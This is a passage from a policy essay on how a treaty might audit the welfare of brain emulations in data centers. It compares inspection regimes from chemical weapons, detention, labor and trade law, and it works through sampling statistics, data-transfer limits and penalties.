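| 10,000 terabytes | 56 hours | 46 days |
| 1 million terabytes | 231 days | 12.7 years |

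At the smallest size, the host could send all 20 emulations abroad before counting had to start, 24 hours after the notice. At 1,000 terabytes each, it could just about finish before the inspectors got in, but the counters would record most of the transfer. At 8,000 terabytes each, it could send only two complete emulations in the five days. How well the treaty's timetable works therefore depends on the size of an emulation, which neuroscience hasn't settled.

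The exact size would matter much less if a data limit of the kind Scher and Thiergart suggest started automatically with the notice. Suppose all 2,000 emulations wrote to outsiders nonstop, at 150 words per minute of their own time and six bytes per word. Together they would produce about 240 megabits per second. A limit of 250 megabits per second would let all of this through, but only 23 terabytes could leave over the whole 204 hours, about an eighth of the size of the smallest emulation in the table.

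Hosts might object that the limit of 250 megabits per second unreasonably hampers their normal work, which the Chemical Weapons Convention's *Annex on Implementation and Verification* forbids. The limit would barely affect a host whose emulations write legal opinions, but one whose emulations edit films might have to stop work.

(Guards would still have to watch the doors. Fifty 20-terabyte drives hold 1,000 terabytes and would fit in the trunk of a private car, which the Convention exempts from search.)

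Deletion is much harder to prevent, because no data has to leave the building. A host that keeps its files encrypted can make them unreadable by destroying the key, which might take a second whether the file holds 191 terabytes or a million, and the counters would not register it. Auditors could still discover that 20 emulations were missing, because the host had earlier submitted hashes for 2,000 and could now produce only 1,980, but they couldn't find out how those 20 had lived.

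A chemical plant owner who destroys evidence of a violation destroys only chemicals or papers, but a host who did the same at Millbrook would be killing 20 emulated people. Unless the penalty for a missing emulation is much worse than the penalty for an overworked one, the inspection gives the host a motive to kill the emulations it was meant to protect.

### Stop, slow down or carry on?

Freezing the site would prevent this, if the host obeyed. *An International Agreement* takes a similar approach to ordinary AI. If inspectors can't get enough assurance that chips aren't doing forbidden work, the owner must power the chips off, and inspectors or approved devices check that they stay off. At Millbrook, the host would save every emulation's state and keep the emulations stopped until the auditors had finished.

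A stopped emulation would presumably feel nothing and, when it restarted, remember no gap. For the 20, this is clearly better than another 23 years of unbroken work. But the other 1,980 could lose time with friends outside the data center. Hanson calculates that emulations at this speed could meet comfortably in virtual reality only within about 15 kilometers of each other, so many of their friends might well run in neighboring data centers. After a 204-hour freeze, those friends would have lived another 23 years without them.

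The host might also never restart the paused emulations, which would be hard to distinguish from death. If it went bankrupt during the inspection, 2,000 people could stay switched off until someone agreed to pay for the electricity.

Slowing the emulations to human speed would be gentler in some ways. The 20 would endure eight and a half more days of overwork instead of 23 years, and auditors could talk to them. At full speed, an emulation would wait nearly three hours for a human to finish a ten-second question. Hanson expects the cost of running an emulation to be roughly proportional to its speed, even far above and below human speed. If so, running all 2,000 at human speed would take only as much computing as two racks normally perform, and auditors might be able to tell from a power meter whether any were still running fast. But a slowed emulation would fall behind its friends almost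 as far as a frozen one.

A short freeze is probably the best compromise. As soon as the notice arrived, the host would pause every emulation and save it, with its logs, to sealed on-site storage. Resident inspectors, or a team that could arrive within two hours, would check the seals and let everyone restart. The emulations' friends elsewhere would be 83 days older, which is unpleasant but bearable. If the host deleted anyone later, the auditors would still have the saved state, so the host would have much less reason to do it. Saving the states may not be a great burden, since Hanson thinks emulations could afford to archive themselves at least every five subjective minutes.

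This leaves the inspectorate with 2,000 duplicates that somebody must eventually delete. Deleting a copy that has never run, while the original carries on, seems much less serious than deleting the original. Some emulations may disagree, and they should have a say before a treaty makes the procedure compulsory.

### Which racks to open

Once inside, the auditors have 84 hours to find the 20 racks. A program in a secure enclave could read all 2,000 logs, but it wouldn't detect a false log. Auditors have to confirm that each log belongs to the machine it describes, compare the machine's memory with what the host declared, and interview the emulation. If this takes two auditors half an hour per rack, and each auditor works eight hours a day, checking every rack within the 84 hours would take 72 auditors. According to Tucker, governments' trial challenge inspections used teams of about ten.

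The auditors therefore check a random sample, and simple counting gives its chance of success. Let N be the number of racks, D the number that break the rule, and n the number that auditors check. Write C(N, n) for the number of different ways to choose n racks out of N. A sample misses every offender only if all n racks come from the N − D innocent ones, and there are C(N − D, n) ways for that to happen. If every sample is equally likely, the chance of finding at least one offender is:

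1 − C(N − D, n) / C(N, n)

In D.I.R.E., inspectors saw five of a fictional laboratory's 15 rooms. There are 3,003 ways to choose five rooms from 15. If one room is bad, 2,002 of those choices miss it, so inspectors choosing at random would find it a third of the time. If three rooms are bad, only 792 choices miss all of them, and inspectors would find at least one 74% of the time.

The next table applies the formula to Millbrook's 2,000 racks.

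| Racks that break the rule | Racks to check for a 90% chance of finding at least one | Auditors needed |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 45 | 2 |
| 20 | 217 | 8 |
| 5 | 738 | 27 |
| 1 | 1,800 | 65 |

Eight auditors would probably catch the host, which would have to open only 11% of its racks. If it offered 20%, as the British did with their bunkers, the chance of catching it would rise to 99%. But sampling is a poor way to find a single victim, since auditors would have to open 90% of the racks to have a 90% chance of finding one bad rack.

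These figures assume that auditors recognize every breach they look at. If they missed one in five, checking 217 racks would give them an 84% chance instead of 90%.

The auditors can also use their judgment to choose racks. At Tucker's workshop, John Walker advised inspectors to concentrate on areas of concern and look for anomalies. At Millbrook, an anomaly might be a rack whose power use never dips, although its emulation supposedly spends a third of its time doing something other than work. Two more auditors could check 56 suspicious racks. They should keep those results separate, because the formula doesn't apply to racks picked for a reason.

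The auditors could be emulations too. Hanson imagines police who send temporary copies of themselves to study private information and report only the violations they find. An auditor running at Millbrook's speed would experience the three and a half days as 9.6 years, and could interview people without slowing them down. But if the inspectorate ended these copies afterward to protect a host's secrets, it would have little standing to criticize how others treat emulations.

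### When emulations move between racks

The formula treats each rack as either in violation or compliant for the whole inspection. But a data center can move a program from one rack to another during that time, and may have good reasons to, such as a failing machine.

Moving emulations hardly lowers the chance of detection if the moves are unrelated to the inspection. Suppose the host reshuffled all its emulations at random between checks. Each check would have a one-in-a-hundred chance of finding one of the 20 emulations, and 217 checks would still find at least one 89% of the time. The formula fails if the host moves emulations in response to the auditors. If it could always move the 20 out of the way, the auditors could visit all 2,000 racks in turn and find none of them.

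The auditors can make the formula valid again by having the host commit to a record before they draw the sample. The host would list which emulation was on which rack at one agreed moment and submit a hash of every saved state. A short freeze at the start of the inspection would be a natural time to do this. The auditors would then draw their sample from the saved states and examine those, even if the racks were running something else by then, using the hashes to check whether anyone had altered them. Both sides should contribute to the random numbers so that neither can predict or steer the draw.

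Auditors would also want to prevent emulations from being moved later, or at least detect it, because they still have to interview them. Scher and Thiergart describe a secure processor that would sit beside an AI chip, save snapshots of the chip's memory, and control which other chips it could communicate with. In 2024 they thought engineers could probably design and test one version in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips. An emulation of several thousand terabytes would be hard to move undetected past the traffic-intercepting devices that Baker and colleagues propose, though researchers would have to develop these first.

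### What the report could and could not say

Suppose the draw goes about as expected, and auditors find that two of the 217 emulations have had no time off. They could describe the two cases in their report, state that the logs matched hashes from before the notice, and record that the inspected state took the full 108 hours to let them in.

They could also estimate the scale of the problem. Two racks in 217 suggest about 18 in 2,000, but with a sample this small, the true number could be anywhere from three to about 63 at 95% confidence.

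The two emulations shouldn't have to wait for this. Even the 72 hours that the Convention allows for a preliminary report would be another 8.2 years for them at Millbrook. A welfare treaty should let auditors order time off for an emulation as soon as they find a breach.

The sample would miss all 20 offending racks one time in ten, so a check of this size would have a 90% chance of catching a host with that many. A clean result would not make Millbrook 90% likely to be innocent, because that probability also depends on how strong the suspicion was beforehand. If a government had thought there was an 80% chance of 20 offending racks and a 20% chance of none, a clean result should reduce its suspicion to 29%. If only one rack broke the rule, the sample would miss it 89% of the time.

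Even after a perfect score on hours off, the auditors would not know whether the emulations were happy or what was happening in buildings the host had never registered. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) likewise acknowledges that its proposed checks on monitored AI chips can't rule out work in secret data centers. It considers the checks worthwhile anyway, because under most plausible rules monitoring would cover all the largest data centers. That is less reassuring for emulations, because the host at Millbrook needed only 20 racks to overwork 20 people, and 20 racks would fit in one large room.

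## Who would request an inspection on behalf of emulations?

If the rules were copied from the Chemical Weapons Convention, probably nobody would request an inspection on behalf of emulations. To request a challenge inspection, a government must openly accuse another, and none has done so even over chemical weapons, which could threaten its own citizens. Treaties on prisons and workplaces let inspectors visit without an accusation. Under one trade agreement, a labor union can start a case against a single factory.

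### Why no government has asked

No member requested a challenge inspection between 1997, when the Convention took effect, and July 2025, according to OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025). There seems to have been none since. FDD's *Countering Iran's Covert Chemical Weapons Program* (2026), a memo from a Washington think tank that wants more pressure on Iran, still described the procedure as unused in February 2026. The OPCW's staff can't act in the governments' place, and the Director-General reminded members in OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the 110th Session* (2025) that the staff "cannot initiate any investigation".

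Governments have often suspected each other of violations. The United States was already accusing Iran of breaching the Convention when Tucker's workshop met in 2002, and has formally judged it to be in breach since 2018, but has never requested an inspection there. Cuba accused the United States of a violation at Guantánamo Bay and didn't request an inspection either.

One explanation is that requesting an inspection is politically damaging. The workshop's participants thought many countries would take a request as a "slap in the face" if private talks hadn't come first. The damage probably also grows the longer countries go without a request, because the first in decades would be a much bigger event than the fifth in a year.

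Governments also fear retaliation. Greengarden, in *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention*, suggests that several governments could make a request jointly so that no single one takes the blame, and adds that the Executive Council would probably block a retaliatory request as frivolous. The second point is weak, because blocking any request, honest or spiteful, takes three quarters of the Council.

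A third worry is that a request could expose intelligence sources. The requesting state has to explain its suspicion to the Council, and the workshop expected anything said there to leak. Greengarden replies that in Syria a requesting state could have relied on thousands of videos victims had posted online. That answer wouldn't work for a data center, because bystanders can't film what happens to an emulation.

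A government that requests an inspection also risks the inspectors finding nothing. In 2017 OPCW inspectors twice visited Syria's Barzah research center, under a special decision of the Council rather than as a challenge inspection. Syria had more than five weeks' warning of the first visit, and the inspectors didn't see every area. They reported nothing inconsistent with the Convention. In April 2018, after a chlorine attack killed about 43 people in Douma, the United States, Britain and France fired missiles at three Syrian sites, including 76 at Barzah. Greengarden thinks they should have requested a challenge inspection instead, but a government already convinced that Syria was violating the Convention at Barzah had little reason to want a third clean report.

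Finally, governments have found easier ways to investigate. Over the past decade the OPCW has sent special missions to Syria, Iraq, Ukraine, Britain and elsewhere, usually to find out whether someone had used a chemical weapon. OPCW (2026) lists four reports, the latest from January 2026, that identify Syria's armed forces as responsible for chemical attacks. However, such missions need the cooperation of the state they visit, and the Director-General described 12 years of "obstruction and deception" by Syria's former government. They also tend to start from victims and contaminated ground, and outsiders would have no access to similar evidence that an emulation had been mistreated.

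Defenders of the challenge inspection can reply that an unused power may still deter, and that a perfect deterrent would never need to be used. Some evidence suggests that governments take the power seriously. FDD lists possible challenge inspections at nuclear sites among the reasons Israel, which signed the Convention in 1993, never ratified it. But in that case the threat helped keep a country out of the treaty, which was not its purpose.

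The record alone can't show whether perfect deterrence or general timidity explains the absence of requests. The long-standing accusations against Iran suggest timidity. Participants in Tucker's workshop thought that one or two challenge inspections a year would be healthy, and that the first was already overdue after five years.

Disuse also has practical effects. By the end of May 2025, 51 members hadn't told the OPCW which airport or other point of entry its inspectors should use, and 107 had given it no information about radio frequencies. The OPCW still trains inspectors for challenge inspections, but it warns that such gaps could seriously delay an inspection.

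### Why emulations would have fewer defenders

Governments support arms inspections mainly for their own security, since a neighbor's nerve agent could kill their soldiers. A neighbor's overworked emulations pose no such threat, and a government that requested a welfare audit would bear all the burdens described above for the benefit of emulations in another country.

Governments sometimes act on behalf of their citizens abroad, but no one knows whether an emulation would inherit the citizenship of the person who was scanned. If it did, a small country could gain 10,000 citizens who were all copies of one person, and it might be reluctant to claim them. Emma, a composite of thousands of people, would have no obvious country.

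The government with the most authority over a host would often have the least reason to use that authority, because it collects the host's taxes. The governments of the host's customers also benefit, because the work is cheap. Any country with its own emulation hosts would have to expect a retaliatory request if it requested an inspection.

Competitors have the strongest selfish motive to demand an inspection. A host that gives its emulations their time off pays more for each working hour, so it would want an inspection of any rival that doesn't. Human workers losing their jobs to that rival would also want it inspected.

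This motive could be useful, but a competitor might also file complaints to disrupt a rival's business or to get someone inside the building. A welfare treaty could therefore let competitors submit evidence, but shouldn't let them send an observer or see anything beyond the public report.

### One vote to start, or one vote to stop

The voting rules in an inspection treaty matter a great deal when few governments want to act. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, one government can start an inspection and only a large majority can stop it. The IAEA can start one on its own initiative.

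*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, the 2025 draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, would make an inspection much harder to obtain. A member can request a challenge inspection, or the treaty's Executive Council can propose one after its technical staff have analyzed the evidence. Either way, the Council must approve it by consensus. At first the Council would consist of the United States and China, so each could veto any inspection, including one of its own data centers.

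Once the Council has agreed, the draft is stricter than the Chemical Weapons Convention in several ways:

- The inspected country must provide access within 24 hours.
- During those hours, officials from a member country may watch the site and inspect anyone who leaves, as well as any vehicle.
- A country may have to accept up to 20 challenge inspections a year, which suggests that the drafters expect them to become fairly ordinary.

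The inspected country keeps some control because both it and the requesting country must approve the inspectors. The inspectors must protect the inspected country's sensitive information and tell the Council only what is relevant to the treaty.

The veto makes some sense in a treaty that depends on two rivals, because each would look for threats to itself, run its own verification with full access to the treaty's data, and be able to leave if the other kept blocking inspections. Emulations would have no seat on the Council and no way to threaten it. If two governments profited from mistreating emulations, a consensus rule would let either block inspections of its hosts indefinitely.

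The draft's rules for whistleblowers would transfer better. Members must offer whistleblowers and their families asylum, protect them from retaliation, and treat as void any contract that forbids them to report a violation. An employee may well be the first person outside an emulation's world to learn that something is wrong, and would usually have signed a nondisclosure agreement.

The IAEA can seek an inspection without a request from another government, but the state to be inspected can still refuse. Besides complementary access, the IAEA can demand a "special inspection" of a suspicious place. When it demanded one in North Korea in 1993, North Korea refused and announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

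### Visits that need no accusation

Prisoners are a closer analogy to emulations than nerve agents are. They live in a closed place under the control of people who may be mistreating them, and they often have no powerful allies outside. The Optional Protocol to the UN Convention against Torture, which has been in force since 2006 and has more than 90 members, addresses this problem through regular visits to places of detention.

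The Protocol set up an international Subcommittee of 25 independent experts and requires each member country to have its own national visiting body. Both can visit places where people are, or may be, deprived of their liberty. They choose which places to visit and whom to interview, and they can talk to detainees in private. The Subcommittee tells a government when it is coming to the country, but can pick particular prisons once it is there. Under its guidelines, the national bodies should be able to visit any place of detention at any time without warning.

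A government consents to the Subcommittee's visits when it joins the Protocol, so no one has to accuse it of anything before a visit. It can then object to a visit to a particular place only on urgent and compelling grounds of national defense, public safety, natural disaster or serious disorder there, and only if those grounds temporarily prevent the visit. A declared state of emergency isn't enough in itself, and commercial secrecy isn't one of the permitted grounds.

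These rules don't guarantee entry. In 2016 the Subcommittee suspended a visit to Ukraine because officials wouldn't let it into places where it suspected the security service was holding people. It returned a few months later. In 2023 it abandoned a visit to Australia after two Australian states obstructed it. But a refusal under the Protocol is conspicuous because a government has few acceptable reasons to give.

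The right to a private interview would be the most valuable part of the Protocol for emulations, and the hardest to reproduce. Prison inspectors can ask the guard to leave and close the door, but a host could later read the conversation out of the emulation's memory, or restore the emulation to its state before the interview and find out what questions upset it. A private interview would therefore need hardware that recorded every later attempt to read, copy or reset that emulation. The Protocol also forbids reprisals against people who talk to inspectors, and a host could retaliate simply by deleting the emulation.

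The existing Protocol probably wouldn't cover an ordinary emulation host. It applies to detention that a public authority has ordered, encouraged or tolerated, and its drafters had human bodies in mind. Inspection reports under the Protocol also normally stay confidential unless the government agrees to publish them.

Labor inspection is an older model. Convention 81 of the International Labour Organization, adopted in 1947 and ratified by about 150 countries, lets inspectors enter any workplace subject to inspection at any hour without notice. They can question the employer or staff in private, demand records and take samples. They have to tell the employer that they have arrived unless they think this would compromise the inspection.

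Convention 81 allows inspectors to see trade secrets that managed access would hide from them, but they face penalties for revealing those secrets, even after they have left the job. They also cannot have any financial interest in the firms they supervise. These rules work partly because the inspector and the firm are usually subject to the same courts. A foreign auditor with diplomatic immunity would be harder to punish.

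Labor inspectors must keep the source of a complaint absolutely confidential, and must not even hint to the employer that a complaint led to the visit. This rule is also worth copying almost unchanged, because a host that learned an emulation had complained could restore the emulation to a state from before it thought of complaining.

Such secrecy works only if inspectors also make enough routine visits. Suppose they made five visits a year because of complaints and five routine ones. A host that saw them arrive would know there was a 50% chance that a complaint had prompted the visit. With 50 routine visits, the chance would be about 9%.

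Convention 81 relies on each government to inspect its own firms, so it wouldn't stop governments from competing for hosts by inspecting loosely. The United States and China have joined neither Convention 81 nor the Optional Protocol.

### How a union can start a case against one factory

The US-Mexico-Canada Agreement (USMCA), a trade agreement in force since July 2020, lets one government act on behalf of workers in another country through a procedure called the rapid response mechanism. As Congressional Research Service's *USMCA* (2026) explains, the mechanism came about because some members of Congress doubted that ordinary disputes between governments would be enough to enforce the agreement's labor rules. It deals with individual workplaces and covers only the rights to form unions and bargain collectively.

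The main version is between the United States and Mexico, and in a typical case it works roughly as follows:

1. Someone petitions the US government about a Mexican workplace. Brookings' *Assessing the USMCA Rapid Response Labor Mechanism in Mexico* notes that any person, group or government can do this. The petitioners are often Mexican unions.
2. The US government reviews the petition within 30 days.
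3. If it finds the complaint credible, it asks Mexico to investigate and to fix any problem.
4. If the two governments can't settle the case, a panel of experts can decide whether the employer has denied workers their rights.
5. If it has, the United States can impose a penalty on that workplace's exports.

The US Trade Representative's *Chapter 31 Annex A; Facility-Specific Rapid-Response Labor Mechanism* lists the loss of tariff benefits among the penalties. According to Legis1, the United States can ultimately turn away goods from repeat offenders.

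Unlike the challenge inspection, this procedure has been used. The American Economic Liberties Project's *First Comprehensive Review of USMCA Labor Cases Shows Tool Delivered Wins* counts 37 American cases at 36 workplaces between July 2020 and June 2025. HR Policy Global's *USMCA's Rapid Response Mechanism Hits 38 Cases, 6 under Trump 2.0* (2025) puts the total at 38 by August 2025, including six opened that year. The total is probably higher now.

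Most of the pressure comes before any final penalty. One of the earliest cases on the U.S. Department of Labor's *Labor Rights USMCA Cases* page involved a General Motors plant in Silao, where workers voted down their old collective agreement in August 2021. Wallace (2026) reports for the US Chamber of Commerce that by February 2026 the two governments had agreed 12 times on formal plans to fix problems. Panels are rarer. In March 2026 one found a "severe" denial of rights at the Camino Rojo mine (USTR 2026), which Legis1 counts as the second panel victory for the United States.

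In a typical settlement from August 2026, the car-parts maker Yazaki promised to stay neutral in union matters at its factory in León and to respect the rights of minority unions. USTR's *United States Announces Successful Resolution of Rapid Response Labor Mechanism Matter* (2026) adds that the United States then resumed liquidation, the final settlement of customs duties, for the factory's goods. While liquidation is on hold, goods can still cross the border, but the importer can't be sure what it will owe.

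The United States has its own reasons for pursuing these cases. *The Rapid Response Labor Mechanism of the US–Mexico–Canada Agreement* (Bown 2024) presents the mechanism as a response to Mexican workers' weak labor rights, a long-running political problem in US-Mexican trade. American unions had complained for years about competing with people who couldn't bargain for better pay. Emulations might similarly find allies among human workers and law-abiding hosts who would otherwise have little interest in them.

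The mechanism has clear weaknesses as a model. Bown notes that both governments devoted considerable money and staff to it. Benjamin Davis of the United Steelworkers, quoted by the American Economic Liberties Project, thinks it has had some impact in some places but hasn't significantly changed conditions for Mexico's working class. It has handled only a few dozen workplaces in five years, so it can't replace routine inspection.

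It is also one-sided. It formally covers both countries, but a complaint about an American workplace can go ahead only if the workplace is already under an enforced order of the US labor board. Mexico accepted this as part of an agreement that gave it access to the American market. A poorer country that wanted to sell emulation work to a richer one might have to accept similar terms.

A process that is "rapid" for humans can be slow for emulations. One petition behind the plans announced in February 2026 dated from October 2024. At Millbrook, where emulations ran at 1,000 times human speed, they would have experienced those 15 months or more as over 1,200 years.

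The mechanism's future is uncertain too. ICPA's *Labor* (2026), an importers' tracker of the agreement's current review, reports that the subject moved onto the formal negotiating agenda in late July. The rules hadn't changed as of October 19.

### What to combine with managed access

The procedures differ most in who has to act before anyone can enter the building.

| Procedure | Who can start it | Who can lawfully stop it | Usual warning before access |
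|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical weapons challenge inspection | Any member government | Three quarters of the Council | Up to five days, with minimum notice |
| IAEA complementary access | The IAEA | Nobody, though some places can offer a substitute | 24 hours |
| Draft superintelligence treaty | A member or the Council | Any member of the Council | 24 hours |
| Detention visits | The Subcommittee or a national body | The government, temporarily and on narrow grounds | None required for a particular place |
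| Labor inspection | The inspector | Nobody | None |
| Rapid response mechanism | Anyone, by petition | The government that receives the petition | Not an inspection; cases can take months |

For registered data centers, the detention and labor models are clearly better than the challenge inspection. A country that joined a welfare treaty would agree in advance to unannounced visits, and the inspectorate would choose where to go. Anyone, including emulations, employees and competitors, could send the inspectorate evidence, and it would never reveal which visits had followed a complaint.

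Managed access would then apply inside the building. A host could cite trade secrets to limit what auditors saw, but not to delay their entry. The Optional Protocol and Convention 81 offer little guidance on setting those limits, because both let inspectors see nearly everything. Facility agreements like those under the Chemical Weapons Convention would fill that gap.

Hosts would object that a surprise visit leaves them no time to protect confidential information. This is a fair complaint in a factory, where staff have to cover equipment and lock up papers. In a data center, most of the protection could come from permanent access rights, sealed hardware and auditing programs that both sides had already approved, which the host could keep in place year-round.

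The Optional Protocol's two levels of inspection could also help with inspecting the most sensitive software. National inspectors, subject to the courts of the host's country, could examine the timestep and other settings under a duty of secrecy like that in Convention 81. International auditors could interview emulations and check their numbers and conditions under managed access, and could also check that the national inspectors were doing their job. A corrupt government could still tell its inspectors to ignore a harmful setting, but it would then have to explain why the international auditors kept meeting distressed emulations at hosts that its inspectors had given perfect reports.

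Unregistered buildings would still need something like a challenge inspection. The Chemical Weapons Convention's voting rule seems right for these, since it is hard enough to find one government willing to request an inspection. The inspectorate should also be able to start one, and a yearly limit, like the 20 in the draft superintelligence treaty, would reassure governments that feared harassment.

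### Making inspection worth accepting

A government that profits from lax rules needs a reason to join such a treaty. The Chemical Weapons Convention gives governments one by restricting trade. Since 2000, its members have not been allowed to trade the chemicals on its second list with non-members. The draft superintelligence treaty would let only members buy AI chips, under supervision, and its commentary suggests that members could also stop renting computing power to non-members.

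Restricting the supply of chips could put strong pressure on emulation hosts, which would need enormous numbers of them. According to the commentary, TSMC makes around 90% of the most advanced logic chips, and only ASML makes the lithography machines needed to produce them. The pressure would be much weaker on a country with its own chip industry, and China is building one.

Restricting market access is probably a better way to improve treatment, because governments can apply it to one data center at a time. Members could charge a duty on emulation work from any host that had not passed an audit. In the earlier example, a 50% duty would raise the abusive host's cost from $1.00 to $1.50 per working hour and remove its advantage in those markets. A decent host in a lax country could avoid the duty by requesting an inspection itself, even if its government had refused to join the treaty.

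Penalties for cheating would have to reflect the chance of getting caught. Suppose a host saves $5 million a year by secretly denying its emulations their time off. If auditors have a 10% chance of catching it each year, the penalty must exceed $50 million to make cheating unprofitable on average. If frequent visits raise the chance to 50%, the penalty only has to exceed $10 million. A host that refused entry should face at least the same penalty as one that failed an inspection, or refusing would be cheaper.

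It also matters who decides on the penalty. FDD notes that the OPCW's members have recommended collective trade restrictions only against Syria. They also suspended Syria's voting rights in 2021, eight years after it joined. *The Restoration of Syria's Institutional Rights in the Organisation for the Prohibition* (Abdulghany, 2026) reports that the Council restored them in July 2026, after a change of government. Under the rapid response mechanism, the importing country can put a factory's customs accounts on hold without needing a majority of the world's governments to agree.

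Trade penalties would not reach every host. A host that sold only to non-members would lose nothing, and a company outside the treaty could use abused emulations to design a car and then export it. Customs officers can trace a wire harness to a factory in León, but they can't trace the engineering work behind a finished product in the same way.

The penalties could also hurt the emulations. If a host lost its export market, its emulations could lose the hardware they run on, where a factory worker might lose only a job, so refusing all of a host's work would be dangerous. Members could instead accept the work, withhold part of the payment, and use that money to keep the emulations running until the host fixed the problem or someone else took over hosting them.
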